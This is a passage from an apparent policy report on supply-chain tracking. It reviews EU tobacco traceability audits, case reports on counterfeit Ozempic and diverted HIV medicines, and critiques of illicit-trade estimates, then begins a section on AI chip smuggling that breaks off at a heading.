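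National rules add further barriers. Romanian customs officers can carry out only administrative investigations and must leave criminal matters to other agencies. In Belgium and Romania the health ministry is responsible for the tobacco treaty, although it may know little about seizures. All four countries have voluntary agreements to exchange information with tobacco manufacturers, but their customs authorities did not know what the agreements contained.

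The EU-level records of seizures are weak too. No EU law obliges member states to collect complete data on illicit tobacco, so whatever they send is voluntary. It reaches OLAF by three routes:

- The annual statistics cover all seizures, by product and brand.
- A customs database has details of the people, companies and routes in particular cases.
- A third system records whether the cigarettes were genuine or counterfeit, but only for products covered by the EU's agreements with manufacturers.

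To work out how many genuine packs had leaked from a particular route, an analyst would need information from all three. In October 2025 there was still no automatic way to transfer all of it from national systems to the EU's, and the auditors could not rule out that some seizures had been counted in the wrong year.

OLAF also lacks access to the EU's Import Control System 2, which collects information on goods entering the EU. The Commission's tax and customs department can use this data, and the auditors think it would help OLAF pick out suspicious consignments sooner. They want the Commission to give OLAF the data it needs by 2029, which seems a long time to allow, since OLAF is itself part of the Commission.

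Petri Sarvamaa, who led the audit, told journalists that criminals succeed "because gaps remain in coordination, information, and enforcement", according to Health Policy Watch's *EU is Failing to Stem Illegal Tobacco Trade and Rising Health Risks*. The audit gives good evidence that these gaps exist, but much less evidence that closing them would reduce smuggling. The auditors criticise the Commission for never having measured the effects of its actions.

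The audit did not test the tracking system, so it does not show whether officers looked up the codes on any of the forty seizures. With the EU's central database, an officer could trace a coded pack to a warehouse in another member state without waiting for a colleague there to reply. A lookup would be much less useful for cigarettes from illegal factories, which have either no codes or copied ones.

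### Over 200 billion codes and no public results

By February 2023 the EU's tobacco system held data on 112 billion codes, according to Joossens and Roman, who work for the campaign group Smoke Free Partnership. By October 2026 the total was well over 200 billion. These figures show that factories are printing and registering codes on a huge scale, but not whether officials ever search the database.

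In October 2025, Joossens and Roman looked for evidence of the system's use and found no report on whether it was effective. They did not know whether it had helped any investigations, or whether all the relevant police forces could see the data. A year later, when the system had been running for more than seven years, they still found no comprehensive public assessment. They want an independent assessment every year.

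Officials may be using the data without saying so publicly. Investigators have good reasons not to explain how they caught a smuggler, and a customs officer may look up codes every day without telling a campaign group. But the Commission could publish how many searches were made, how many investigations used them and how many seizures followed, without helping criminals. Medicines regulators have at least said in a survey that they use their system.

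A 2020 study for OLAF proposed analysing the tobacco data regularly, without waiting for someone to find a smuggled pack, and automatically raising "red flags" when patterns of trade changed. For example, a brand's exports to one country might suddenly triple, or a shop near the border of a high-tax country might order far more cigarettes than its customers could buy. The tracking rules already allow officials to set automatic alerts of this kind, so the proposal depends more on having analysts than on passing new laws.

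The analysis could even give clues about packs that were never in the database. If legal sales in one town drop sharply while prices stay the same and sales in similar towns hold steady, local smokers may have found an illicit supplier. Joossens and Roman cite research suggesting that officials can use suspicious trends in legal retail sales to target enforcement at the right areas.

Red flags would also have a base-rate problem. A shop may order more because a competitor closed or tourists arrived, and a rule that flagged 1% of 100,000 shops would pick out 1,000, most of them probably innocent. But these false alarms do less harm than one at a pharmacy counter, because nobody has to stop a sale and inspectors can start with the most extreme cases and check them against customs and tax records before visiting anyone.

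## Case reports: fake and diverted medicines under serialisation

In an American case involving tens of thousands of bottles, patients found the wrong pills in their HIV medicine before anyone challenged the false sales records that came with it. In a European case, fake injection pens passed through wholesalers in three countries, even though scanning their codes produced a clear warning.

Regulators' notices and court papers sometimes show why a particular fake got through, which alert statistics can't. Four of the five cases below involve Ozempic, Novo Nordisk's injection for type 2 diabetes, which many people also use to lose weight. The fifth is a group of linked cases involving HIV medicines.

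| Case | What was false | Who noticed | Did the serial number help? | How far the goods got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozempic, EU and Britain, 2023 | Medicine and pack, with codes copied from genuine packs | Someone in Britain, and probably firms that scanned packs | Yes, but at least one wholesaler seems to have ignored the warning | Wholesalers in Austria, Germany and Britain |
| Ozempic, Austria, 2023 | Medicine and pen label | Patients and hospitals | No, because the sale bypassed pharmacies | Patients |
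| Ozempic, US, 2023 | Pen label, needles, leaflets and carton | Not published | It told pharmacies what to look for | Thousands of units in the legal supply chain |
| Ozempic, US, 2025 (two seizures) | Packs with genuine lot numbers | Novo Nordisk told FDA | In April yes, in December apparently not | Hundreds of units, then dozens, in the legal supply chain |
| HIV medicines, US, 2017–2021 | Sales records and, in some bottles, the pills | Patients and pharmacies | Apparently not | Patients |

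### Fake pens with used codes

In October 2023, German prosecutors began investigating a wholesaler in the district of Lörrach over fake Ozempic. According to *Ozempic-Fälschung*, a report on PTA IN LOVE, a German news site for pharmacy assistants, the wholesaler had received 199 fake packs from an Austrian wholesaler and passed them on to a British one in early September. The packs were then recognised as fake in Britain.

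*Falsified Ozempic (semaglutide) pens identified at two wholesalers in the UK* (2023), a notice from the British medicines regulator, MHRA, confirms that the wholesalers had bought the pens from legitimate suppliers in Austria and Germany. MHRA accounted for all the pens, and none had reached a British patient.

The fake packs had batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers from genuine Ozempic packs, according to EMA, the EU medicines agency. When firms scanned them, the database showed the serial numbers as inactive. EMA does not say who had deactivated them. A pharmacy may have done so when it sold the genuine packs, or a wholesaler may have done so for export.

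The forger probably printed the same code on many packs. PTA IN LOVE lists a single serial number for one of the two affected batches, and the German regulator later referred to "the" falsified serial number of that batch. If so, a wholesaler that scanned the whole delivery could have noticed the repeated number even without a database.

The German wholesaler should have scanned the packs because it bought them from another wholesaler. Regierungspräsidium Freiburg (2023), the regional authority that supervises such firms, reminded the trade of this duty in its first public warning, on 5 October. It added that nobody may supply a pack whose scan is suspicious, even if the outside looks normal.

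A day later, the same authority filed an inspection report on a wholesaler in the region. *GDP Non-Compliance Report documents numerous Deviations at German Wholesaler*, a trade news item on good distribution practice (GDP), says that the firm had ignored warnings from securPharm, Germany's verification system, failed to vet its suppliers and kept inadequate records of its purchases and sales. The report names neither the firm nor Ozempic, but the region, authority and dates match. If it was the same firm, the database may well have given the right warning before the packs left for Britain.

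The Austrian wholesaler probably lost its licence. EMA confirms that regulators in both countries issued non-compliance statements against the wholesalers in the Ozempic case, partly for not following security measures. *GDP Non-Compliance Report for Austrian Wholesale Distributor* describes an inspection on 3 October 2023 of another unnamed firm, which had exported medicines and bought them from outside the European Economic Area without permission.

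The first fake packs were apparently meant for export out of the EU, according to a letter from BASG, the Austrian medicines regulator (*Warnung vor gefälschtem Ozempic® in Österreich*, 2023). Such packs never reach a European pharmacy, and Great Britain had already left the European system, so the wholesalers' own scans were the only code checks on the route.

In *European Medicines Agency warns about falsified Ozempic products*, the Finnish regulator Fimea credits checks of the safety features with uncovering the fakes in both the EU and the UK. This does not necessarily contradict the German prosecutors, because they described only one of the shipments. But the fakes in that shipment had left the EU before anyone stopped them.

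### Pens sold outside the pharmacy

BASG's *Warning of counterfeit Ozempic®* (2023) says that several people in Austria needed hospital treatment after using suspected fakes. The reported symptoms, low blood sugar and seizures, suggested that the pens contained insulin. Investigators traced the batch to a doctor who had probably not obtained the pens from a pharmacy.

A laboratory in Karlsruhe confirmed that suspect Ozempic pens had been falsified. They contained insulin glulisine instead of semaglutide, Ozempic's active substance, according to *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches*, from EDQM, a European medicines-quality body. PTA IN LOVE reports that someone had stuck new labels over pens of Apidra, a genuine insulin product, and that the patients had bought the pens from a cosmetic doctor.

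The serial number could not protect these patients. Austrian law lets doctors supply medicines only as samples or through an in-house pharmacy. This sale appears to have involved neither, so it took place outside the system of compulsory scans. The insulin pens may once have had valid codes of their own, but those would have been on the original boxes, and nothing linked the pens to them once someone had taken the pens out.

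The fake boxes were also very hard to recognise, but the pens inside were easy to tell from real Ozempic pens. They were a darker blue, had a clear window where the original has a grey surround, and came with different needles. In October 2023, German authorities therefore asked pharmacists to open every pack of Ozempic and look at the pen before supplying it.

The German regulator withdrew this request after several months without new fakes. It argued that securPharm would raise an alarm if anyone scanned the known code again. This argument holds for more copies of the same code, but not for copies of the code on an unsold pack.

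### Three seizures in the United States

Fake Ozempic has entered the legal American supply chain at least three times since 2023, according to FDA (2025), and the serial number was more useful in some cases than in others.

In December 2023, FDA announced that it had seized thousands of units. It told pharmacies and patients to reject packs with lot number NAR0074 and serial number 430834149057. FDA does not say that every seized pack had this serial number, but it listed only one, which suggests that many did. If so, a wholesaler that recorded each pack's serial number could have seen the repeats and would have had good reason to stop the goods. However, the industry was then in its grace period for pack-by-pack records.

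The forgers had copied the carton, the pen label, the leaflets and even the needles. Because the needles were fake, FDA could not confirm that they were sterile. Five people had reported non-serious side effects from the lot.

Novo Nordisk told FDA about a second group of fake Ozempic packs on 3 April 2025, and FDA seized several hundred units six days later. The packs carried a genuine lot number but fake serial numbers. According to HealthDay's *FDA and Novo Nordisk Alert Consumers to Counterfeit Ozempic* (2025), only packs with both this lot number and a serial number starting with 51746517 were counterfeit. Checking the lot number alone would have either passed every fake or rejected every genuine pack in the lot.

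If Novo Nordisk never issued these serial numbers, a verification request to the company would have exposed any of the packs as fake. A routine scan at the pharmacy counter would have done the same, but American law does not require one. FDA does not say how Novo Nordisk found out about the packs, but a suspicious customer may have sent it a verification request.

In the third case, Novo Nordisk alerted FDA on 18 November 2025. On 5 December FDA announced that it had seized dozens of fake units, again with a genuine lot number. This time FDA published no serial number and told people to check the print on the pen. The fake has "EXP/LOT" to the left of the expiry date and lot number, while the real pen has it above them.

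By November 2025, American wholesalers had been required to exchange pack-by-pack records for almost three months. The fakes may have entered the supply chain before the requirement began, or a seller may have supplied convincing records with them. The FDA has not published enough information to tell.

FDA also told patients who had received pens from the same lot through Novo Nordisk's assistance programme to keep using them, because those pens were genuine. Fake and genuine packs with the same lot number were therefore in circulation. A precise way to tell them apart prevents patients from throwing away good medicine, even after fakes have entered the supply chain.

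### Real bottles with invented histories

Gilead Sciences makes several widely used HIV medicines and sells them in the US only through authorised distributors. It sued a network of wholesalers and pharmacies over bottles, most of which were originally genuine Gilead products.

*Memorandum Decision and Order* (Donnelly, 2023), written by the federal judge in the case, summarises the following allegations. Buyers paid homeless or drug-addicted patients cash for their HIV medicine and for empty bottles. The buyers cleaned off the patients' labels and invented sales histories for the bottles. Shell companies then sold the bottles to established, licensed wholesalers, which sold them to pharmacies. When one shell company attracted attention, it closed and another replaced it.

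Thousands of the bottles still contained the right medicine. Others held a different drug, most often the antipsychotic quetiapine. One patient testified that he lost consciousness for 24 hours after taking it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's March 2026 press release, *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*. Patients who took the wrong drug also missed doses of the medicine that controlled their HIV.

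*Fake HIV medication reached U.S. pharmacies—and patients* (2022), by the Partnership for Safe Medicines, which campaigns against counterfeit medicines, puts the total at 85,247 bottles worth $250 million. According to the Department of Justice, one wholesaler, Safe Chain Solutions, bought and resold more than 28,000 black-market bottles between April 2020 and September 2021.

Gilead learned of the scheme from patients and pharmacies. Weaver (2026) reports in the Miami Herald that in August 2020 Charles Boyd, one of Safe Chain's owners, texted his brother and co-owner Patrick about a patient who had opened a bottle and found different medicine. Some pharmacists might have noticed sooner, since many of the bottles were dirty or had damaged seals. In one case, the pharmacist missed a fake and the patient caught it.

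Gilead Sciences' *Second Amended Complaint* (2021) alleges that Gilead asked Safe Chain at least five times for the sales history of the first reported bottle. Safe Chain did not provide it until February 2021, six months after the report. In the meantime, it bought over 8,000 more bottles from the same supplier for over $20 million. The law already required a sales history with every bottle, but this requirement was of little use to Gilead while Safe Chain refused to hand the history over.

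Gilead then obtained two versions of another bottle's history. The version Safe Chain had given a pharmacy listed a direct sale from Gilead to the supplier, which was not an authorised distributor. The version Safe Chain later sent to Gilead listed an authorised distributor between them. Gilead checked its sales and found it had never sold the listed lot to that distributor. The distributor confirmed that the supplier was not its customer.

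Other records contained errors that a careful buyer could have caught without asking anyone. Some described the same drug arriving at several places in different states on one day, or a firm selling a drug before receiving it. The prices were also suspicious, because Safe Chain was paying less than Gilead's list price for medicines that had supposedly passed through several companies, each of which would normally add a margin.

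Serial numbers seem to have played little part in this investigation. Sellers did not yet have to list them in their records, so Gilead compared lot numbers. That method exposes a false history only if the supposed buyer never received any bottles from the lot. If the records had listed each bottle's serial number, Gilead could have looked up who first bought that bottle.

The European system would have had a good chance of catching these bottles much earlier, because the first pharmacist would have decommissioned each bottle's code before the patient sold it. In the United States, the manufacturer could still confirm the code as valid on a bottle that someone had bought back on the street.

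The Boyd brothers accepted a permanent injunction in Gilead's civil case (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, *Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, 2024). In October 2025 a jury convicted them of crimes including conspiracy to traffic in medical products with false documentation. In March 2026 Patrick received 18 years in prison and Charles 20. The Partnership for Safe Medicines lists the case as under appeal.

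### A warning is only useful if someone acts

In its lawsuit, Gilead accuses another wholesaler, Scripts Wholesale, of selling over 54,000 bottles with false histories between 2017 and 2021. In January 2021, FDA's criminal investigators told Scripts that it had bought and resold a counterfeit bottle of another company's HIV medicine. Shortly afterwards, FDA told Scripts that a second supplier was under investigation. Two days later, according to Donnelly's account, Scripts sold its remaining 370 bottles from that supplier to a pharmacy. Scripts told Gilead that it had no reason to think the documents were false.

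This case resembles that of the German wholesaler that ignored its securPharm warnings. Both firms had licences, and both had been alerted to the problem. Even when a check works perfectly, a licensed firm can ignore the result and sell the goods, at least until they reach a buyer who repeats the check. In Europe that buyer is often the pharmacist.

Scripts also argued that a bottle of genuine Gilead medicine could not be counterfeit just because its paperwork was wrong. It compared the bottles to "gray market" goods, genuine products that dealers resell outside the manufacturer's preferred channels. Judge Donnelly rejected this in July 2023 and found that Gilead was likely to win its trademark claim. She reasoned that the invented histories hid that the bottles came from street purchases, and that accurate histories help Gilead control quality and carry out recalls.

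The preliminary ruling kept a savings account with about $5.5 million frozen and did not settle the facts. But it means an American manufacturer may be able to sue over a false record without waiting for the FDA to act, even when the product and its code are real.

### False codes and false records

A false code is one that a forger invented or copied from another pack. A false record misstates where a pack has been, though the pack's code may be genuine. The Ozempic packs in Europe had false codes, while the HIV bottles had false records. Some of the HIV bottles also had the wrong contents, which neither a code nor a sales record can reveal.

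Three checks are available, and each catches different problems:

| What is false | Did the manufacturer issue the code? | Has a dispenser already used the code? | Do earlier sellers' records agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented code | Fails | Fails, because the code is not in the database | Fails |
| Copied code | Passes | Fails if a dispenser has already supplied the genuine pack | Usually fails |
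| Genuine pack with a false history | Passes | Fails only if a dispenser has supplied the pack before | Fails |
| Genuine pack with swapped contents and a true history | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Comparing sellers' records catches the most fraud, but it is the slowest check and depends on an honest firm directly before or after the false entry in the chain of sales. Gilead could disprove the false histories because it had its own sales data and its distributors told the truth. If a real distributor had secretly sold the bottles and confirmed an invented buyer, the records would have matched despite being false.

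This problem is more relevant to AI accelerators because smuggled chips are genuine, so a chip register would have to detect false statements about who holds them. The HIV case suggests that a regulator should compare each firm's report with those of its suppliers and customers soon after a sale, rather than wait for a complaint. Gilead found false entries quickly once it had the documents, but by then the bottles had been reaching pharmacies for years.

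### Which cases come to light

Case reports cover only discovered schemes, which may be the clumsy ones. Patients complained when their HIV medicine bottles contained the wrong pills, but those who got the right pills in a clean bottle with a false history had no reason to complain. pharmaphorum's *Gilead takes legal action against counterfeit HIV drug network* reports that Gilead seized thousands of bottles with false documents but had received only a limited number of reports of wrong contents. Without those reports, the scheme might have lasted much longer.

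Gilead and Novo Nordisk are also unusual because they sell expensive brands and can afford laboratories, investigators and long lawsuits. A company that makes cheap generic tablets has less reason to buy back a suspicious bottle and test its glue, so fakes of its products are less likely to become public cases. Much of the detail about the HIV scheme comes from Gilead's side of the lawsuit, and Gilead benefits if courts restrict sales outside its chosen distributors. The criminal convictions support its account of Safe Chain, but many of its claims against other firms remain allegations.

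The reports cannot show deterrence either, because a forger who sees a serial number on a pack and gives up leaves nothing for a regulator to find. FDA's three Ozempic seizures fell from thousands of units to hundreds and then dozens, but three cases are far too few to tell why. Better records could have helped companies catch fakes earlier, forgers could have been making fewer pens, or FDA could have found a smaller share of the fakes.

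Fakes sold outside licensed pharmacies may not appear in the records. WHO (2024) warned of three falsified batches of Ozempic in the Americas and Europe, including one found in Brazil in October 2023, so the problem extended well beyond the countries that scan every pack. EMA and HMA (2025), the EU agency and the network of national regulators, have warned people about buying weight-loss medicines from illegal websites. Buyers can check the national register by clicking the EU logo that registered online pharmacies must display. Someone who buys from an unregistered site will probably receive a pack that no pharmacist has scanned. If it makes them ill, their doctor may be the first person to ask where it came from.

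## Market estimates: whether tracking reduced illicit trade

Nobody has shown that tracking reduced the illicit trade in cigarettes. The European Commission thinks the trade kept shrinking at the same pace as before after the EU's tracking system started in 2019, and attributes part of the decline to the system. A study that Philip Morris International commissioned estimates that the illicit share in 2025 was the highest in more than a decade. The two estimates may cover different years, and neither separates the effect of tracking from that of taxes, policing and other changes.

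### Counting what people hide

Researchers can estimate illicit trade by counting seizures, collecting discarded packs, or comparing taxed sales with what smokers say they smoke.

Seizures are the easiest measure to count but the hardest to interpret, because they depend on both how much smugglers move and how much of it officers catch. A 20% rise in seizures could mean that smugglers moved more or that customs bought better scanners. Tracking is also supposed to help officers catch more, so a system that worked well could make illicit trade look as if it were growing.

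Seizures are also a small sample. OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, helped seize just over 427 million illicit cigarettes worldwide, according to a 2025 OLAF report cited by the European Court of Auditors. In 2025, the authorities closed an illegal Belgian factory where each machine could make about a million cigarettes an hour. One such machine running non-stop would take 18 days to replace the cigarettes OLAF helped seize. National customs services seize many more on their own, but nobody knows what share of all illicit cigarettes they catch.

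Researchers can see what got past customs by picking up empty cigarette packs in the street and using the health warning or tax stamp to work out where each was meant to be sold. The sample need not be huge, since about 6,600 packs in each of two years would be just enough to tell an illicit share of 10% from one of 9% if the packs were a random sample.

But litter isn't a random sample, because it misses people who smoke at home and cigarettes that dealers sell loose. A Belgian pack in a French gutter may have come from a smuggler or from a commuter who bought it legally. A good counterfeit looks like a local pack, so researchers often need the manufacturer to identify it, and the manufacturer may be paying for the survey. The EU's tracking codes could help, because a government could collect packs itself, scan them, and look up where each was supposed to go.

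The third method treats the gap between consumption and taxed sales as illicit. If people smoke 100 billion cigarettes and taxed sales are 90 billion, the illicit share is 10%. But smokers tend to understate how much they smoke, and if they report only 90 billion, the estimated illicit share falls to zero. If the understatement stays constant, the estimated trend is still roughly right. It becomes misleading if smokers grow less candid over time, which could happen as smoking becomes less respectable.

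Figures in the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive* (2026) show how easily this method can mislead. Between 2012 and 2023, the share of people in the EU who smoke fell from 28% to 24%, a drop of about 14%, and sales of all tobacco products fell by a similar 15.45%. Cigarette sales fell further, by 24.7%, presumably because some smokers had switched to other products, such as heated tobacco. Comparing the smoking rate with cigarette sales alone could suggest that smokers had moved about a tenth of their buying to the black market, but most of that gap disappears when all tobacco products are counted.

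### The Commission's finding

The evaluation also covers topics such as health warnings and flavours, and discusses the effect of tracking on illicit trade in only a few sentences. It finds "no significant change in the post-2019 slope in illicit trade". The Commission takes this to mean that the earlier decline continued at the same rate, and concludes that the tracking system probably helped sustain it.

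The finding comes from a report that the Commission ordered from an outside expert, Vardavas. That study combined a review of published research with several sets of data:

- governments' reports under the tobacco treaties
- market data from Euromonitor, a research company
- Eurobarometer opinion surveys from 2012 to 2023
- figures from Statista, a commercial statistics site

These sources are weak for this purpose. Most governments have no estimate of their own to report, and opinion surveys record only what people are willing to say. *Tobacco Taxes and Illicit Trade in the EU*, a note from the Vienna economics institute wiiw, advises treating Euromonitor's data with caution and checking them against independent studies where possible.

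Neither the Commission's passage on tracking nor its description of the study's methods gives an equation, yearly figures or a margin of error. The wording suggests a common technique called segmented regression, which fits one line to the years before a change and another to the years after it:

illicit trade = starting level + b × year + c × years since 2019

Here b is the yearly trend before tracking began, and c is the change in that trend afterward. "No significant change" would mean that the estimate of c was close enough to zero that chance alone could explain the difference.

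The Commission did not model what would have happened without the directive. It also says its data cannot show how much any single measure contributed to the results. Elsewhere in the evaluation, it credits taxation with about 40% of the fall in smoking, but it gives no figure for tracking's effect on illicit trade.

The Commission's quality-control body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, gave the draft evaluation a negative opinion in December 2025. It told officials not to draw conclusions that went beyond their evidence and asked for clear lessons on traceability, among other subjects. These criticisms applied to the whole draft, not specifically to the finding on illicit trade. The final version's concluding chapter mentions the tracking system only as one of the parts of the law that use the most resources.

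### What an unchanged slope can mean

An unchanged slope is what we would expect to see if tracking did nothing. It would also appear if tracking cancelled out some other change. In this made-up example, researchers would see the same result in all three cases:

| Effect of everything else on the illicit share | Effect of tracking | Change in the trend |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| Adds 0.2 percentage points a year | Removes 0.2 points a year | None |
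| Removes 0.2 points a year | Adds 0.2 points a year | None |

The third case may seem perverse, but it could happen if better policing reduced smuggling while tracking drove some buyers to illegal factories.

The Commission's inference holds only in the second case, so it depends on evidence that other pressures grew after 2019. *Smoke Rings* (Khoruk and Fares, 2026) provides some, describing a surge in illegal production in Western and Central Europe. But border closures during the pandemic probably made smuggling harder for a time, and the Commission doesn't weigh such pressures against each other in its passage on tracking.

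A study of this kind could also miss a real effect. Suppose the illicit share was falling by 0.2 points a year and tracking doubled this to 0.4. Suppose also that researchers have five yearly estimates on each side of 2019, each typically wrong by half a point. The standard error of the change in slope, a measure of how far chance alone would usually move it, would be:

√2 × 0.5 ÷ √10 ≈ 0.22 points a year

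The real change of 0.2 is smaller than that, so most studies would report no significant change even though tracking had doubled the rate of decline. The Commission's finding is therefore poor evidence of whether tracking worked.

The European Court of Auditors found no reliable and independent estimate of the size of the EU's illicit tobacco market. A 2020 study for the Commission proposed ways to produce one, but the Commission has not done so since. Only four of the member states the auditors surveyed had official data for an estimate, and others relied on industry-funded studies. An inaccurate estimate can still show the right trend if it is wrong by the same amount every year, but that is hard to check without an independent one.

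The auditors want the Commission and member states to agree on a method for estimating the illicit market and to make regular estimates by 2029. The tracking system will be ten years old by then, and it will be too late to measure the market as it was before the system started in 2019.

### The industry's higher figures

The best-known estimates come from an annual study by the accounting firm KPMG. It estimated that illicit cigarettes made up 10.3% of EU consumption in 2025, or 41.8 billion cigarettes, according to EU Reporter (2026). Euro2day's *Greece is the European leader in the reduction of illegal cigarettes* says that KPMG's client was Philip Morris International and that the share had not exceeded 10% since 2014.

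| Estimate | Year | Illicit cigarettes in the EU | Share of consumption | Lost tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | 2025 | 41.8 billion | 10.3% | €16.7 billion |
| Oxford Economics | 2024 | 39.2 billion | 9.2% | €14.9 billion |
| Commission, using outside studies | 2023 | No independent estimate | No independent estimate | €13 billion |

The 2024 figures are from Oxford Economics' consulting report *An economic assessment of the drivers of the illicit cigarette trade* (2026). According to the report, tax is one of the main drivers of the trade, but good enforcement can help contain the problem.

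Philip Morris has an interest in high estimates of illicit trade because it uses them to argue against steep tax increases. RTTNews' *EUR 16.7 Bln In Lost Tax Revenues As Illicit Cigarette Consumption Rises* reports that Massimo Andolina, the company's president for Europe, blamed "excessive tax hikes" and product bans for worsening trends in France and the Netherlands. The auditors note that several critics have challenged the KPMG study and advise caution in using it.

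The client's interest doesn't by itself explain why KPMG's estimate has risen. If KPMG exaggerated by the same proportion every year, its estimates would be too high but would still rise and fall with the actual illicit trade. The rise may also be compatible with the Commission's finding, since the surveys behind that finding end in 2023.

The rise may also be smaller than it looks, because the total depends heavily on the estimate for France. KPMG attributes 20.5 billion of the 41.8 billion illicit cigarettes to France, where it puts the illicit share at 41.4%. If the French figure were 20% too high, correcting it would lower the EU's share to about 9.5%.

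The illicit share can also rise without any growth in smuggling if legal consumption falls. Legal cigarette consumption in the EU has fallen by 44% over the past twenty years, according to Eunews's (2026) summary of the KPMG study. KPMG's figures imply legal consumption of about 364 billion cigarettes in 2025, and therefore about 650 billion twenty years earlier. If smokers had bought the same 41.8 billion illicit cigarettes then, the illicit share would have been 6%. Regulators who want to know whether tracking works should therefore look at the number of illicit cigarettes as well as the share.

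The lost-tax figures need even more care. KPMG's estimate of €16.7 billion works out at about €8 for each illicit pack of twenty. This appears to assume that smokers would have replaced nearly every illicit pack with a fully taxed one, but many would have smoked less or bought a cheaper product.

The International Tax Stamp Association (ITSA), which represents the tax-stamp industry and wants the EU to reform its tracking system, also criticises the Commission. It complains that the Commission reached a positive conclusion despite evidence that the illicit market is growing. ITSA's members could win business if the EU moved towards tax stamps, but its criticism of the Commission's reasoning is fair.

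### Factories that never enter the system

Even a perfect tracking system would affect only part of the illicit market, because much of what smokers buy was never in the system.

| Source of the illicit pack | What the EU database holds |
|---|---|
| Genuine pack from an EU factory, diverted on the way | Its intended market and last reported holder |
| Genuine pack from a shop in a low-tax EU country, resold elsewhere | Its route to that shop |
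| Genuine pack from a factory outside the EU, smuggled in | Usually nothing |
| Counterfeit from an illegal factory | Nothing, or the record of the pack whose code it copies |

Khoruk and Fares report that in 2019, the year tracking began, a quarter of the illicit cigarettes Europeans smoked came from post-Soviet countries such as Belarus, Moldova and Ukraine. EU law does not require factories there to put tracking codes on packs made for their home markets.

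Counterfeits have since become more important. According to Eunews, KPMG estimates that they have grown from less than 1% of EU cigarette consumption to over 5% in twenty years and now make up 44% of the illicit market. The 44% may refer to all 38 European countries in the study, since 44% of the EU's 10.3% illicit share would be only 4.5% of consumption, not over 5%. If the 44% is roughly right, a tracking system that stopped every other kind of illicit cigarette would still leave almost half the illicit market.

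The auditors' seizure evidence, which shows counterfeits gaining share from genuine products, supports the same conclusion. One explanation is that criminals switch to making their own packs when tracking makes it riskier to divert genuine ones. Suppose tracking halved diversion from 20 billion cigarettes a year to 10 billion, but illegal factories raised their output from 10 billion to 18 billion. An official who looked only at genuine packs would conclude that illicit trade had halved, when it had fallen only from 30 billion cigarettes to 28 billion.

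Nobody has shown that tracking caused the shift. The twenty-year growth in counterfeits probably began well before 2019, and the manufacturers' agreements with the EU had already given them a financial reason to prevent leaks of genuine products. High taxes also make it attractive to produce close to the customer. KPMG finds that the trade has moved from Eastern Europe towards France, Belgium and the Netherlands, where a factory can supply buyers without taking cigarettes across the EU's external border.

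These factories can be large. In 2023, with OLAF's help, the Spanish authorities dismantled one that was linked to a criminal network in six other countries. They seized about three million packs of counterfeit cigarettes, which the auditors value at €15 million, and 31 tonnes of raw tobacco worth another €5 million. Because the factory was never registered, the tracking system could not detect that it was operating.

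Tracking what a factory buys might work better, but the EU has no common rules for tracing raw tobacco, machines or other supplies. In July 2025 the Commission proposed closer monitoring of raw tobacco as part of its reform of tobacco taxes. The proposal does not cover machines or other supplies, and it had not become law by May 2026.

Some national rules make the problem worse. Romania allows officials to auction seized machinery and unprocessed tobacco, but has no effective way to check what the buyers do with them, so a machine from one illegal factory could end up in another. In some cases, prison sentences for illicit production are shorter than those for smuggling. An EU working group on illegal factories found no common approach to licensing cigarette machines, registering their identification codes or destroying them after a seizure, but left these matters to the member states.

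This kind of substitution would be much less of a problem for AI accelerators, because nobody can make an advanced one in a rented warehouse.

### Comparing countries

Kenya, Brazil and Türkiye are among the countries that combine tax stamps with tracking, and they launched their schemes at different times. Even a large fall in illicit trade after one of these launches would be hard to attribute to tracking. A stamp that is difficult to copy lets an inspector spot an untaxed pack by eye, so shopkeepers might stop selling such packs even if nobody searched the database. A government that launches a new stamp may also hire inspectors, tighten licensing or change its taxes at about the same time.

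A national survey can also miss illicit sales that have moved abroad. Kenyan inspectors can spot cigarettes that were meant for export but sold in Kenya, because the packs carry no stamp. If smugglers responded by selling those cigarettes in a neighbouring country, the Kenyan figures would improve even though just as many packs were escaping tax.

The same tracking rules apply across the EU, so comparing countries there reveals little about whether tracking reduces illicit trade. KPMG estimates an illicit share of 14.1% in Greece, which had the EU's largest decline in 2025, and 41.4% in France. Both countries have had the rules since 2019, so the rules alone cannot explain the gap. Greek officials might make better use of the tracking data, but prices and policing also differ.

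A better test would compare places or products that started tracking at different times. KPMG's study covers 38 countries, including some outside the EU that researchers could compare with EU members. The comparison would be imperfect because EU factories also put codes on the packs they export. Researchers could also compare cigarettes, which the EU has tracked since 2019, with cigars and pipe tobacco, which it has tracked only since May 2024. If tracking works, illicit trade in cigars should fall relative to cigarettes after 2024, though the cigar market is so small that the change might take some years to detect.

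Such tests matter for the treaty as well as for the EU. Joossens and Roman, who support tracking, say the countries that have it urgently need to show that it works against illicit trade.

### Why medicines have no trend line

No comparable series exists for fake or diverted medicines in the United States or the EU, so even a weak before-and-after comparison like the Commission's is impossible.

The main reason is that fakes seem to be very rare in pharmacies. If one pack in a million were fake, researchers would have to test about three million packs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. To tell whether a new law had halved the rate, they would need about 30 million packs from before the law and 30 million from after it, and would find roughly 30 fakes in the first group and 15 in the second. They would also have to open the packs and test some of the contents in a laboratory, because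 a copied code can pass a scan.

The gap between sales and consumption also cannot be used to estimate the trade in fake medicines. Smuggled cigarettes are missing from legal sales figures, but a fake medicine that a pharmacist dispenses unknowingly is recorded as an ordinary sale. A patient who takes it will usually report in a survey that they took the real medicine, because they believe they did.

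The only remaining evidence is counts of known cases, and tracking changes how many cases people find. A pharmacy that begins scanning may discover fakes it would previously have sold unnoticed, so the number of known cases could rise while the number of fakes fell. Europe's older and newer counts also use different definitions of a case, so they can't be joined into a single series.

The American system has no clear start date for a before-and-after comparison, because its rules took effect in stages and small pharmacies are still exempt from some of them. Any change in the number of fakes would be spread over a decade in which the medicines on sale also changed. Demand for weight-loss injections, for example, gave forgers a profitable new product. Many buyers of these injections use unlicensed websites and other sellers that neither system covers, so a fall in fakes at pharmacies could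 also mean that forgers had moved to those sellers.

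## AI chip smuggling, existing records and tracking proposals

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people over servers full of Nvidia chips that had gone to China but were recorded as being in Southeast Asia. The server maker had sales records, serial numbers and auditors, and the smugglers allegedly evaded all of these controls. Congress may now require exporters to check where their chips are, but it would accept periodic inspections as one form of check, and the smugglers allegedly knew how to prepare for those.

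### What the records cover today

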